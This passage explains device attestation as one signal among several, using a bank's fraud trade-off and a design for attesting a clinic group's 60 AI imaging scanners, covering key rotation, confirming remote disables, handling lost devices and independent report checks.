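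Attestation excludes fewer honest users if a failed check doesn't lead to automatic refusal. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, and 2,000 of them have phones that fail for innocent reasons. It also faces 50 fraudsters, 40 of whom use phones that fail. Refusing every phone that fails would lock out 50 honest customers for each fraudster it blocked. If the bank instead asks those users for a second proof of identity and delays their large payments, it makes fraud harder and loses few customers. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that systems that fail could get reduced access or go for repair. Google recommends using Play Integrity alongside other measures.

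Passing attestation should also count as only one piece of evidence. A phone that passes but suddenly requests 400 patient records at night deserves more suspicion than one that fails because its owner installed GrapheneOS.

### Attestation for the clinic's scanners

The scanners suit attestation better than most phones do, because the clinic group owns all 60 and knows exactly what software they should run. The group and the manufacturer could set it up this way:

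- Each scanner has its own attestation key. The group records the 60 public keys on delivery, so a key leaked from another device is useless. GrapheneOS recommends this kind of pairing for phones.
- Each report covers the startup software, the inference engine, the program that prepares images and the model's hash.
- At each weekly contact, a scanner that passes gets the next eight-day key for its model, encrypted so that only its own hardware can open it.
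- A scanner that fails gets no new model key, and a technician examines it.
- After a model update, the server accepts both versions for eight days, because the scanners connect at different times. After that it refuses the old one.

Attestation would also help confirm that a remote disable has worked. The scanner restarts after receiving the command and sends a new report, which should no longer contain the faulty model's hash. Someone who has altered the scanner's software can't make it falsely report that the model is off unless they have also defeated the attestation hardware or the software that takes the measurements.

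A lost scanner passes the check as long as nobody has changed its software, so the group has to remove its key from the list as soon as the nurse reports the loss. If the scanner turns up a week later with altered weights, the check should detect them. But the finder could have used that week to attack the hardware and copy the key, so the manufacturer should inspect the scanner and replace its key before the scanner goes back into use, even if its report shows no problems.

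If only the manufacturer checks the reports, the group has to trust the manufacturer's results, even when the manufacturer's own mistake caused the problem. The group should therefore get a copy of each signed report and the list of expected values so that it can repeat the check.

The group needs to check whether its current scanners have hardware that can protect an attestation key before planning any of this. If they don't, a software update can't provide real attestation, because the only evidence that the software is unmodified would come from the software itself.
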